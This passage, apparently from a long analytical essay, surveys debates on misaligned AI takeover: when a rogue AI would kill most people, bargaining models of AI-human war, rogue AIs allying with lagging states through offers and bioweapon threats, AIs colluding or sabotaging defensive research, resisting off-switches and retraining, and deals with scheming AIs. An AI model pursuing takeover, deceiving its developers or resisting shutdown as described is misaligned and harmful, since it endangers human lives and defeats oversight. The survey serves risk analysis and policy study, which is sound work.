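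Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it might happen within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. He expects robots to spread slowly because they wear out and need expensive repairs. He notes that Starship's delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their intelligence than their hardware, and that very capable AIs might not need them if they can invent self-replicating microscopic machines. Neither has a firm count of the people AI needs today, and Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

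An AI that no longer needs human workers loses this reason to spare them. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would only slow down a superintelligence that was building a power station or designing an experiment. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing her interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writes that he expects human extinction by default after AIs build a robot economy, because they could pursue their goals better without humans.

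*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* offers bees as a counterexample. Bees sting and humans could wipe them out, but humans protect them because they pollinate crops. The comparison works only while the stronger side has no good substitute for the weaker side's work, and an AI would have one if robots could do everything human workers do.

### The case for striking first

People could seriously threaten an AI only slightly more capable than humanity as a whole. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes listed missile strikes, sabotage and building a competing AI among the threats. The commenter argued that once there were enough robots, a lethal virus would make every later stage of the AI's plan simpler and less dependent on what people do. MIRI and Soares think even a superintelligence would have reason to remove people who could build a rival to it, if removing them were easy.

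Another commenter, under Soares's post, doubted that people could threaten a superintelligence by building a rival AI. The commenter argued that a superintelligence would be much better than humans at building its successors, so it should worry more about whether those successors will share its goals. On this view, a human-built rival matters only before the AI is fully dominant. Someone replied, correctly, that an AI can have both problems at once, but the commenter is probably right about the timing. A human-built rival would matter most while the AI's lead was small, which is also when an attack on humanity would be most likely to fail.

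The commenter who favoured the virus saw a tension in Greenblatt's position. Leaving people alive is least risky for an AI that becomes overwhelmingly powerful very quickly, but the commenter understood Greenblatt to consider such a sudden rise unlikely. Greenblatt answers that a slower AI can build up control over time. This works as long as people don't notice or don't react, but it works less well for an AI that has been found out.

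An AI that has won only narrowly no longer has to hide and may control the factories, but some people can still hurt it. Exterminating most of humanity might therefore help it keep power. It could instead target only the people who threaten it, such as the armed forces of countries it doesn't control. That would still be an enormous crime, but it could leave most people alive, including most of the workforce.

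### Threats and rival AIs

A weak AI might also try to frighten people into giving in. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) summarises the researcher Carl Shulman's takeover scenario, in which the AI threatens mutually assured destruction with bioweapons, so that attacking it would be suicidal, and offers technology to countries that collaborate. This strategy works best if most people stay alive, because the AI needs people to bargain with. But Christiano warns that a weak AI may carry out its threats. It might have to prove that its weapon works, or a government might decide that it is bluffing. Many people could then die even though the AI would have preferred them to surrender.

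Competition between AIs makes waiting more dangerous. Christiano points out that a delay of a few days can matter greatly in a war between AIs, which applies to every precaution that would spare people, such as evacuating a city or choosing a slower weapon. A commenter under Greenblatt's notes similarly argued that if another AI with different goals might seize power at any moment, a risky attack today can be better than a safer one next year. The commenter feared that an AI might provoke a nuclear war between humans and then use its robots to rebuild before anyone else could. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity. The commenter added that AIs that faithfully serve rival groups of humans would have the same reason to hurry, so this danger doesn't depend on misalignment.

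### Guarding people, or taking away their technology

An AI worried about what people might do could watch them instead of killing them. Soares expects killing to be easier, and points out that clever people would try to subvert the monitoring. One commenter suggested giving every person several superintelligent guards. The commenter thought the guards' machines would be as secure as those the AI used everywhere else, so it wouldn't need to invent a special system for controlling humans. The guards could also maintain the places where people lived.

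The energy needed to guard people shows why the two sides reach different conclusions. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If a guard could run as efficiently as a brain, five guards for each of eight billion people would use 800 gigawatts. That is about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, a negligible amount for an AI that could harvest the Sun. But it is also nearly a quarter of the electricity the world generates today, and current chips are far less efficient than brains, so an AI that had only just won couldn't guard everyone this way. Soares's claim is much stronger for that AI than for the dominant one he usually has in mind.

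The AI could instead destroy people's technology, as another commenter under Soares's post suggested, but if it did so all at once, many people would starve even though the AI had killed nobody directly. Modern farms need fuel, factory-made fertiliser and electric pumps, and most people live in cities that depend on trucks and refrigeration for food. The number of deaths would depend on how quickly the survivors could relearn older ways of farming, which feed far fewer people from the same land.

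This strategy would also endanger an AI that still ran on human infrastructure, because it would destroy the AI's own power supply. A more careful AI would seize the chip factories and large data centres and leave farms and transport working. People can live without advanced chips but can't train a powerful rival AI without them. This is probably the best alternative to mass killing for an AI that has won narrowly, because it would have to guard a limited number of buildings rather than eight billion people. It would still have to defend those buildings against armies.

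### Failed attempts and many rogue AIs

Even if mass killing is usually a bad strategy, some AI may still try it. A commenter under Soares's post pointed out that the first AI to try to wipe out humanity may well be too weak to do it. Another commenter expected a long, destructive war between humans and an AI barely more capable than they are, which would cripple civilisation without destroying it.

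A failed takeover attempt can be almost as deadly as a successful one. The discovered AI in the table has a 25 per cent chance of killing most people, but in nearly half of those cases it then loses, either because its industry collapses or because the survivors defeat it. So there is about a 12 per cent chance that most of humanity dies and the AI still loses. An attack that does not kill most people could still kill hundreds of millions.

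Greenblatt notes that an attempt at mass killing is more likely if there are more rogue AIs, because they will be in different situations. If each rogue AI independently has a 2 per cent chance of both being in a situation where mass killing would help it and having the means to act, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ for n AIs. This is 18 per cent for ten AIs, 64 per cent for fifty and 87 per cent for a hundred. The calculation exaggerates the danger if many of the AIs are copies of the same system, since copies in similar positions would tend to make the same decision. But it may also understate the danger, because it assumes that the AIs judge their situations correctly, when the AI most likely to attack is the one that most overestimates its chances.

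The commenter who favoured the virus didn't think the number of AIs mattered much, because almost any misaligned AI without complete dominance would gain from killing most people. Greenblatt accepted that the number matters less on that assumption. It matters most if killing is usually a mistake, because much of the danger then comes from the exceptions.

### When killing pays

Mass killing is a bad strategy for an AI that is still gaining power unnoticed or can't run its industry without people. It is almost pointless for an AI that has the resources to guard everyone. It makes the most sense for an AI that can do without human workers but isn't yet safe from human opponents, especially if a rival or the threat of discovery makes waiting dangerous.

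How long an AI would stay in that position depends on whether robots or dominance comes first. Cotra thinks AIs might keep firm control of the world while still needing people for physical work. If that is right and robots take as long as Lee expects, an AI could become secure before it could replace its workers, and might never have a good moment to kill most of them. If robots arrive within ten years, an AI might be able to survive without people while governments could still destroy it. A cornered AI is dangerous in either case, because it might attack even if it needed human workers and was likely to lose.

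## When an AI and humans would fight instead of settling

An AI that could beat humanity in a war might still prefer not to fight one. A war would destroy some of the power stations, factories and computers that both sides want, and the AI might lose. States face similar choices, and most of their disputes end without fighting. Theories of why some disputes lead to war are a reasonable guide to when an AI and humans would fight, as long as each side could still hurt the other.

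### A settlement that both sides prefer

James Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why two sides would fight instead of making a deal. War destroys things that both value, so they would do better to agree beforehand on a division that reflects their strength. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stops them from agreeing, as well as why each side hopes to gain from fighting. The economists Baliga and Sjostrom likewise argue that the balance of power can't explain a war by itself.

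Suppose an AI and humanity dispute the world's resources, worth 1 in total. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p, but the AI loses a and humans lose h from the war itself, in the same units. The AI expects p − a from fighting, so it will accept any larger share. Humans expect 1 − p − h, so they will agree to any AI share smaller than p + h. Both sides therefore prefer any AI share between p − a and p + h to war. This bargaining range has width a + h, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

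If p is 0.6, a is 0.1 and h is 0.15, the AI expects 0.5 from a war and humans expect 0.25. Both sides do better than they would from a war with any deal that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.75. If the AI gets 0.6, for example, it is 0.1 better off than in a war, and humans are 0.15 better off.

The model measures each side's costs relative to what that side stands to win, so an AI that wants control of the world badly enough has a small cost a, even if it expects to lose half its computers. Fearon also assumes that the sides can divide what they are fighting over, or compensate each other for it, and that neither likes gambling. He thinks the assumption about gambling holds for nearly all state leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception. It might not hold for an AI whose goal requires total control, since a guaranteed half of the world would be of little use to it and it might prefer an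 even chance of getting everything.

### Disagreement about who would win

Now suppose the AI believes its chance of winning is 0.9, while humans still believe it is 0.6. The AI will not accept less than 0.8, and humans will not concede more than 0.75, so no settlement is acceptable to both. With these costs, this happens whenever the AI's estimate of its chance of winning is more than 0.25 above the humans' estimate.

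Fearon argues that such a disagreement can persist because each side has private information and a reason to lie about it. Ignorance alone doesn't explain it, since the two sides could compare their evidence. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia underrated Japan's army, and Japan couldn't correct the mistake. The Russians wouldn't have believed Japan if it had simply said its army was stronger than they thought, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would be in a similar position. It could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but humans would then repair it.

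The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to AI. He considers only AIs whose goals conflict with ours, that can anticipate what others will do, and that have roughly human-level power. Much weaker AIs would pose little danger. He compares much stronger ones to people stepping on anthills, who have no reason to bargain because the ants can't do them serious harm. The AIs could fight a war without a government. One system could act alone, or many could wage a guerrilla campaign inside a human state.

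Goldstein expects both sides to find it unusually hard to judge who would win. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. The war might be mostly digital, with few past conflicts to learn from, and some weapons, such as germs, would work on only one side. Developers can't reliably work out an AI's plans from its internal workings, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

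Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the two sides to disagree about the odds, although equally uncertain sides could agree on them. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and each side may bluff. Human leaders who think of AIs as obedient tools may also assume that humans are certain to win, and might not even realise that there was anyone to bargain with. In the example above, such leaders would concede at most 0.15 to an AI that wouldn't accept less than 0.5.

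Experience with human crises suggests that bargaining might not correct these mistakes. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government lowered its estimate of its chances of winning because an opponent refused to back down.

### An AI that is getting stronger

The two sides may fail to make a deal even if they agree on the odds. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is 0.6 now but will soon rise to 0.95, with a long future after the rise. Humans who fight now expect 0.25 of that future. If they wait, the AI can expect 0.85 from fighting (its 0.95 chance of winning minus the 0.1 it would lose in the fighting), and it won't settle for less. Peace therefore leaves humans at most 0.15, so they do better by attacking now.

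A permanent deal that gave the AI 0.7 would be better for both sides. Humans would keep 0.3, and the AI would get more than the 0.5 it expects from a war today. But once the AI was stronger, it would gain by demanding more, and humans would know this in advance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking it.

The AI can't necessarily solve the problem by being generous at first. In Fearon's full model, the side that is growing stronger can hand over everything until its power rises, and the cost of war is a single payment. If its chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂, its opponent still attacks when

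δp₂ − p₁ > h(1 − δ)²

where δ is how much the opponent values each period relative to the one before. With chances of 0.6 and 0.95, humans attack if δ is above about 0.65. If each period lasts a year, only very impatient humans would wait.

In this model, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Humans dealing with a misaligned AI might reasonably fear both the peace and an invasion. Goldstein adds that an AI that expects a preventive attack has a reason to strike first. He expects AI's power to grow because developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear abruptly, and AIs may help build better AIs. Abrupt changes are especially dangerous because they leave less time to renegotiate. He cites later work by Fearon, which found that rational opponents can often avoid war if the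 balance of power changes gradually.

This is probably the most worrying part of Goldstein's analysis, since better information wouldn't remove the problem. But his analysis treats humanity as a single decision-maker. A company that earns money from an AI, or a government that relies on it for defence, may not want to attack it even if humanity as a whole would gain. Governments may also worry more about each other than about AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's explanations of war to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before any of them succeeds. Such a war could kill many people even if no AI had rebelled.

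### Off-switches and surprise attacks

Some concessions are hard to make because they change who would win the next dispute. In 1939, Stalin demanded a few tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

Goldstein thinks an off-switch would cause the same difficulty. An AI that agreed to one would become weaker and would have to trust humans not to switch it off. Letting the AI improve itself creates the reverse problem. Even limited permission makes it stronger, and humans would have to trust it not to use that strength to demand more.

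The advantage of striking first can also make every deal unstable. Suppose the AI has a 0.75 chance of winning if it attacks first but only 0.45 if humans do. It would need a share of at least 0.65 to give up a surprise attack, but humans would do better to launch one themselves than to concede more than 0.60. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

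Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars by itself. The European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914, and he thinks the advantage mainly makes other causes of war more dangerous. It could matter more for an AI whose best weapon is a software flaw that humans might find and repair at any time.

### Wars with no obvious place to stop

If a war starts, the number of deaths will depend on whether the two sides limit it. In a limited war, they fight to improve the terms of a later settlement. In a total war, each tries to disable the other completely. Goldstein represents this choice as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to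 do so.

Human enemies can sometimes reach that level of confidence without negotiating, because certain limits are obvious to both sides. These limits, which the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, include coastlines, national borders and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. Many depend on symmetry. For example, an army may spare enemy cities because the enemy could retaliate in kind.

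Goldstein argues that an AI and humans would lack most of these focal points. AIs may have no cities or territory, and they may have no civilians, since any AI could join the fighting. In that case, humans couldn't offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of their own. Data centres may also be inside human cities, so humans might not be able to attack an AI without killing many other people.

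Fearon thinks a few states should be able to solve this kind of coordination problem easily by communicating, and an AI could propose limits to humans in plain language. The lack of traditional boundaries may therefore matter less than Goldstein suggests. The lack of symmetry is harder to fix, because an AI with copies in twenty countries would lose far less if humans destroyed one data centre than humans would lose if it destroyed one city.

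### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes remedies for each cause of war. To reduce disagreement about the odds, he would improve tests of militarily useful abilities, invest in research on AIs' internal workings, run war games and design AIs to analyse evidence more like humans do. To prevent sudden shifts in power, he would cap the growth of AI capabilities and restrict AIs' ability to improve other AIs. In the example above, a cap that kept the AI's chance of winning below 0.85 could make peace better for humans than attacking now, but only if the AI later left them nearly the most it would give up to avoid war.

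Goldstein also proposes creating focal points. Developers could keep civilian and military AIs separate, and governments could give AIs their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's suggestion that enemies publish "price lists" for acts of war. Humans might announce which cluster of computers they would destroy if an AI destroyed a particular city. Goldstein also recommends trading with AIs and giving them a place in democratic politics, because there is some evidence that trading partners are less likely to fight and that democracies almost never fight each other.

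Some of these ideas work against each other. Goldstein suggests building AIs with very different designs so that they find it hard to act together, but AIs that can't act together can't make a peace that binds them all. A territory would give humans something to threaten, but it could also give AIs a base that humans couldn't inspect. Capping capabilities is the most direct answer to the commitment problem and doesn't require humans to trust the AI, though competing companies and governments would have to trust each other.

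### Giving AIs something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein develop the idea of trade in much more detail in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that present law pushes humans and AIs towards war. An AI is its developer's property, and a developer whose AI matches its goals by 40 per cent has a strong incentive to switch it off or retrain it if an 80 per cent match is possible. The AI expects this and resists, which provokes a stronger human response, perhaps from governments.

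They model this as a game in which each side either leaves the other alone or attacks, trying to permanently disempower or destroy it. The table gives the payoffs, with the humans' first.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. If it doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. The AI also does better by attacking in either case. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

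Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because an AI that already expects to be switched off has little more to lose. They think a legal right not to be switched off wouldn't help much either, because humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit the AI only at humans' expense. They propose instead letting AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can.

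Salib and Goldstein expect peace to come from a very large number of ordinary bargains rather than from a contract to refrain from war, which would be useless because the victims of a breach might not survive to sue. In one such bargain, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain makes both sides a little richer, so destroying the other side means losing all the gains from future trade. AIs would also have property that a court could take away, which could deter them from fraud or violence.

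Larger gains from trade make peace easier to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that trade raises the payoff from mutual peace to 6,000 each. An AI facing peaceful humans would then do better by trading than by attacking. But a side that expects to be attacked should still attack, since it would otherwise get nothing. Each side should therefore keep the peace only if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If the payoff were 10,000, a chance above one in six would be enough. Trade can make peace stable, but mutual fear could still start a war.

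Trade could also speed up the shift in power that makes a deal difficult. An AI that earns money can buy more computers, which increase both its wealth and its chance of winning a war. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this worry but argue that the incentives for peace are strong enough to make the expected effect of the rights good wherever they have any effect. Their reply is most convincing if trade remains valuable to the AI for a long time. If everyone can see that the AI will eventually stop needing humans, the prospect of future trade gives it less reason to keep the peace now.

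Salib and Goldstein think humans may have something to offer for longer than most people expect. Even if AIs become better at every job, their time may be so valuable that they pay people to do the less important work. This economic principle, called comparative advantage, is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that people would earn enough to live on, or that an AI would gain more from their work than from the land and energy they use.

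A dominant AI has even less need for a bargain. If it has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and fighting would lose it the equivalent of 0.1 per cent of everything, it would rather fight than leave humans more than 0.2 per cent. But sparing people would take far less than that, so if humans asked only for their lives, even a war with very small losses would leave the AI worse off than agreeing. The AI would then have a reason to make the deal, but once people could no longer fight back, it would have no reason to keep it and no human court could force it to.

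### Whether compromise is the default

Some sceptics of AI takeover expect compromise unless one agent holds overwhelming power. A takeover attempt is risky, and a capable AI could become very rich by selling its work. If humans were too weak to threaten it, the AI would gain little by killing them. It would also want protection from other AIs, and seizing human property could weaken its own property rights. Today's societies don't rob everyone over 80, although they easily could, partly because younger people expect to grow old themselves. For the same reason, an AI that expects newer models to overtake it might support laws that protect the weak.

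Critics reply that a misaligned AI might obey the law only until it could safely break it. AIs could also agree to respect each other's property while taking everything from humans, as human groups have often upheld the law among themselves while seizing outsiders' property. An honest AI might not become rich, because developers could train competitors that do the same work for less. And if human labour became almost worthless, the materials in a city might be worth more to the AIs than anything its inhabitants could sell them.

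The sceptics are right that different goals don't by themselves lead to war. In Fearon's model, whenever fighting would harm both sides, there is some peaceful deal that both would prefer. But the sceptics' argument is strongest when power is divided among many AIs and changes slowly. If one AI is gaining power quickly, humans' comparable strength today may give them a reason to attack before they lose the chance. Laws that protect humans would also need support from AIs that lose something by upholding them, which is easier to imagine if the AIs can't easily agree on whom to exclude.

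### Limited war, total war and surrender

The bargaining model measures losses in value rather than lives, so it can't be used to estimate a death toll. But different causes tend to produce different kinds of war. If the two sides fight because they disagree about their chances of winning, the early fighting should show them who is stronger. They might settle after attacks on data centres, power lines and computer networks. This could still kill many people, especially if hospitals and water systems lost power, but neither side would need to destroy the other.

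A war over a future shift in power is harder to stop. The two sides learn little from fighting because they already agreed about the odds, and a ceasefire would let the AI resume growing. Humans might start such a war, and they would then have to keep fighting until they had destroyed the AI's ability to grow or lost. They might bomb data centres in their own cities and shut down power grids that they also depend on. The AI could have a reason to kill large numbers of people if it no longer needed them as workers. Of the causes of war in Fearon's model, a future shift in power is the most likely to lead to total war.

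Surrender would probably cause the fewest deaths at first. If the AI's chance of winning were 0.95, a war would leave humans worse off on average than getting nothing, because the harm they suffered in it (0.15) would outweigh the value of their 0.05 chance of winning. They should accept almost any terms that let them live, and the AI would avoid its own losses from fighting. But people who expect the AI to kill them after they disarm have no reason to surrender. An AI that intended to spare them would want to prove it, perhaps by altering its own code so that it couldn't break its promise. To check the change, humans would need to understand how the AI works internally better than they do now. If they surrendered anyway, their survival would depend on whether the AI cared about them or expected someone else to reward it for keeping them alive.

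## Whether AIs would side with human factions, and who would win

A state that has fallen behind in AI may fear a rival state enough to side with a rogue AI, and the AIs may also disagree among themselves. A side too weak to win alone might still win with an ally, so the outcome depends largely on who joins whom.

### Four possible line-ups

The simplest war would be all humans against all AIs. But one human faction might join misaligned AIs against other humans, for example by sheltering a rogue AI in return for weapons. Humans might instead fight rogue AIs with the help of loyal AIs. Or two blocs, each made up of AIs and their human backers, might fight each other. The sides could also change during a war, since an apparently loyal AI might have been pretending and a rogue AI might abandon its backers.

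Humans start with control of almost everything physical, including territory, armies and factories, and they do the work of repairing power lines and unloading ships. They also have legal authority, so a government can order a company to close a data centre, or offer an AI property that a court will protect. AIs would bring skill at research, planning and hacking, as well as very large numbers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system by 2030, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a human brain.

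Shulman pointed out to Patel that even an AI that had secretly taken over its own servers would have to worry about humans destroying them. A friendly state could give it guarded buildings, electricity and workers to assemble robots, and would get advanced technology in return. But humans keep these physical advantages only while they control their own equipment. If a government had already let AIs run its army and factories, the AIs wouldn't need an ally, and Shulman thinks the takeover might consist of the army ignoring an order.

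### The price of an ally

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a strength of 40, a leading state has 35 and a lagging state has 25. The stronger side always wins, and the winners divide the world between them. Any two of the three can beat the third, so the lagging state is as useful an ally as either of the others, despite being the weakest.

The leading state offers the lagging state half the world. An even split is a natural offer, since a partner that demanded much more would risk being replaced by the AI. The lagging state thinks the leading state is 90 per cent likely to keep its promise and expects nothing if it doesn't, so the offer is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the lagging state thinks the AI is only 50 per cent likely to keep its word, the AI has to promise it 90 per cent of the world to match that. If it thinks the AI is less than 45 per cent likely to do so, even a promise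 of the whole world is worth less than the leading state's offer.

The AI can promise the lagging state a smaller share of the world if it also makes a threat. Suppose it could do so much damage to the lagging state that siding with the leading state would be worth only 0.20. The table shows the share the AI would then have to promise.

| Chance that the AI keeps its word, in the lagging state's view | Share it must promise without a threat | Share it must promise with a threat |
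|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 22% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |
| 40% | No share is enough | 50% |
| 20% | No share is enough | 100% |

An AI that plans to cheat can promise 90 per cent of the world as easily as 10 per cent, whereas an honest AI would have to hand over what it promised. The lagging state should therefore be most suspicious of the most generous offers.

Winning alongside the AI would also put the lagging state in danger. Once the leading state is gone, the AI has a strength of 40 against the lagging state's 25 and can take everything. Helping the leading state would be risky too, since the lagging state would then face a partner with a strength of 35. The lagging state is safest while all three survive and the other two still compete for its help. It also has to watch how fast the AI is growing, because an AI with a strength above 60 could defeat both states together and would have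 no reason to offer anything for their help.

### Offers and threats to governments

Shulman expects the countries most willing to ally with a rogue AI to be those that lag in AI or are on bad terms with the leading powers, and he mentions North Korea, Russia and China. In his account, the AI could offer them technology to catch up in return for robots and server farms under its control. It could start with things whose benefits are easy to check, and tell each government that another might accept if it refused.

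The AI could combine these offers with the threat of biological weapons. In one version of Shulman's scenario, it releases a disease that kills slowly and gives the cure only to those who surrender, while everyone else visibly dies. It might also track particular leaders through hacked devices and threaten to assassinate them.

Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI could claim it had no wish to harm humanity and promise its partners better treatment afterwards, an offer that would require little of it and might even be sincere. It might also argue more persuasively than the best human politicians, although he doesn't think persuasion is all-powerful. Patel himself suggested that the AI could get round his objection by posing as a criminal gang that needed a server farm. A government is probably more likely to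 drift into such an alliance through a series of small deals than to agree to the whole plan at once.

### Whether a mixed alliance could win

The AI might need few allies if it could make each of them much stronger. Shulman cites the American wars against Iraq, recalling casualty ratios of about 100 to 1 in the initial fighting, largely because American weapons hit their targets more reliably. An AI could improve an ally's targeting without building many new weapons. It might also analyse sensor data to locate the submarines and mobile launchers that let nuclear powers retaliate. Its allies could soon become too dangerous to attack, and rapid industrial growth would then give them the strength they still needed to win.

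The comparison with Iraq is limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If an opponent has ten missile submarines at sea and the alliance has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, it has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. A single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities, most of them belonging to the human ally. Shulman argues that an AI might not care about losing individual copies of itself, so it could be willing to take a risk that would be disastrous for its partner.

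The alliance would also have to survive until it had built its new weapons. Large data centres are easy to find, and opponents might have capable AIs of their own. An AI working with a major nuclear power with advanced industry would be a very serious threat, even if it couldn't have won alone. An AI whose only partner was a poor, isolated state would probably lose if its enemies noticed in time. So an AI allied with a human faction could plausibly win, but much depends on which faction and how long the alliance stays hidden.

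### Loyal AIs that are a few months behind

If some AIs are loyal to humans, the rogue ones may not have this technological advantage. Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, used this possibility to criticise the scenario's ending in *My response to AI 2027*. He argued that if the world's strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, with his own comments, and other researchers joined the discussion.

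Kokotajlo agreed that a rival company with a loyal AI could defeat any particular plan of attack. But he thought a loyal AI six months behind would probably still lose, because the stronger AI could invent a different plan or sabotage the defences. He would be more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of each other. Even then, at least one of them would need a loyal AI, and he expected that making its AI loyal would set a company back by more than three months.

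Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that a six-month lead would matter little if a takeover required physical infrastructure that took years to build. He concluded that the world would be considerably safer if even one company made its AI loyal, which is a reason not to merge all AI development into a single project. Whether he or Kokotajlo is right depends on how fast industry grows. A six-month lead gives the rogue side 1.4 times as many robots if robot production doubles every year, and 64 times as many if it doubles every month.

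However, protecting people from an attack would not be enough to win the war. Kokotajlo pointed out that even if France's power grid and computer networks could resist hacking, France would still have to beat an army of robots built in the United States and China. Another commenter, Abram Demski, noted that in AI 2027 all the defensive technology would come from AIs, which could fail to produce it or produce poor versions.

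Davidson suggested that a company could try to detect this kind of sabotage by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately asking human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence that the AI was hiding something. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the evidence meant. He said that outside experts already have different priorities from AI companies, and few people conclude from this that the companies are evil. Davidson's test seems worth running, but it would help only if the company was prepared to act on an ambiguous result.

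### Why AIs might collude with each other

If none of the AIs were loyal, the second-strongest one might not defend anyone. The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued in the same discussion that several misaligned superintelligent AIs would probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Demski thought that even hundreds of leading companies might not produce AIs that behaved independently, because companies train their AIs with similar methods and data.

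A commenter called GideonF replied that one of three AIs might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in return for 80 per cent of the future, instead of splitting it three ways. Whether it would do better depends on the odds of winning and on whether humans would keep their promise. Suppose the three AIs together would be 95 per cent likely to win, giving each an expected share of about 32 per cent. An AI that sided with humans might win only half the time, so its expected share would be 40 per cent if humans were certain to keep their promise. On these numbers, it should change sides only if it thinks humans are more than 79 per cent likely to keep the promise.

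Davidson asked why AIs would make deals only with each other, since even one group that joined the humans could inform on the rest. Finnveden agreed that humans should offer deals but didn't think this would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected the AIs to find ways to communicate with each other, and doubted that humans would credibly offer them a large share of future resources. He thought humans were less than 50 per cent likely to make such an offer even if it would prevent a takeover.

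Davidson answered that a few people could make the offer on their own, and that they could offer much less if each extra unit of resources mattered less to the AI than the one before. Finnveden accepted this for easily satisfied AIs, which might be happy with a large Bitcoin wallet. But a few people could hardly give an AI lasting legal rights, or weapons to enforce the deal.

They also disagreed about whose promises are more believable. Davidson thought humans had an advantage because they could use legal institutions they wanted to preserve. AIs plotting a takeover would be lying and breaking the law, which would give them less reason to trust each other. He also noted that revolutionaries often turn on one another after a victory. Finnveden expected the AIs to rely less on promises than on arrangements that left each with some bargaining power after the takeover.

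Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought humans could never make a genuine deal with a superintelligence because they couldn't verify or enforce it. The AI might offer them tools for checking its honesty, but would design them to exploit mistakes in human reasoning. This objection is strong if humans have to trust the AI after it has won, but much weaker if the AI does its part first, for example by exposing another AI's plot, and has to trust humans to do theirs later.

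People would still have to judge whether the accusation was true, and a disloyal AI might accuse a loyal one. Finnveden thought sufficiently capable AIs could probably make such disputes impossible for humans to settle, because some facts would be hidden from humans and some arguments would contain errors nobody could find. Davidson expected at least some of the evidence to be simple, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers. He conceded that the AIs might choose only plots too complicated to expose, although this would limit what they could do. That limit is a considerable benefit even if humans can't identify every disloyal AI.

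### Deals with AIs that cannot yet win

Humans have more to offer an AI that has little chance of taking over by itself. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris consider AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI could help a more powerful successor take over and hope for a reward, or it could help humans prevent the takeover. Humans can negotiate with it openly, but the successor doesn't exist yet and may have different goals.

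Stastny and colleagues compare the first option to betraying a besieged city in the hope that the conquering army will pay, which has had mixed results for traitors. Under their proposal, an AI might reveal security flaws, show how it had deceived its developers or explain the signals it uses to collude with its copies. The developers would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay invested until better tools made it possible to check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

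In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Finnveden explains why a more powerful AI would be harder to buy off. Suppose humans sincerely offered it half of all future resources. He guesses that they might be 50 per cent likely to keep their promise, and that the AI might halve the offer's value again because it couldn't trust its evidence. The offer would then be worth 12.5 per cent of the future to the AI, enough to deter it from a takeover attempt that had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of success. He finds deals more promising if the AIs have different goals and struggle to coordinate, because then they can't easily trust each other either.

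Finnveden also roughly estimated that if a leading company promised 10 per cent of its shares to pay AIs under such deals, the risk of a takeover might fall by about 0.14 percentage points, from around 20 per cent. He warns against taking the numbers at face value. The estimate is small partly because it multiplies the probabilities of several uncertain steps, including whether the AIs would cooperate and whether people would take their confessions seriously. It also excludes other deals that AI companies would have made anyway.

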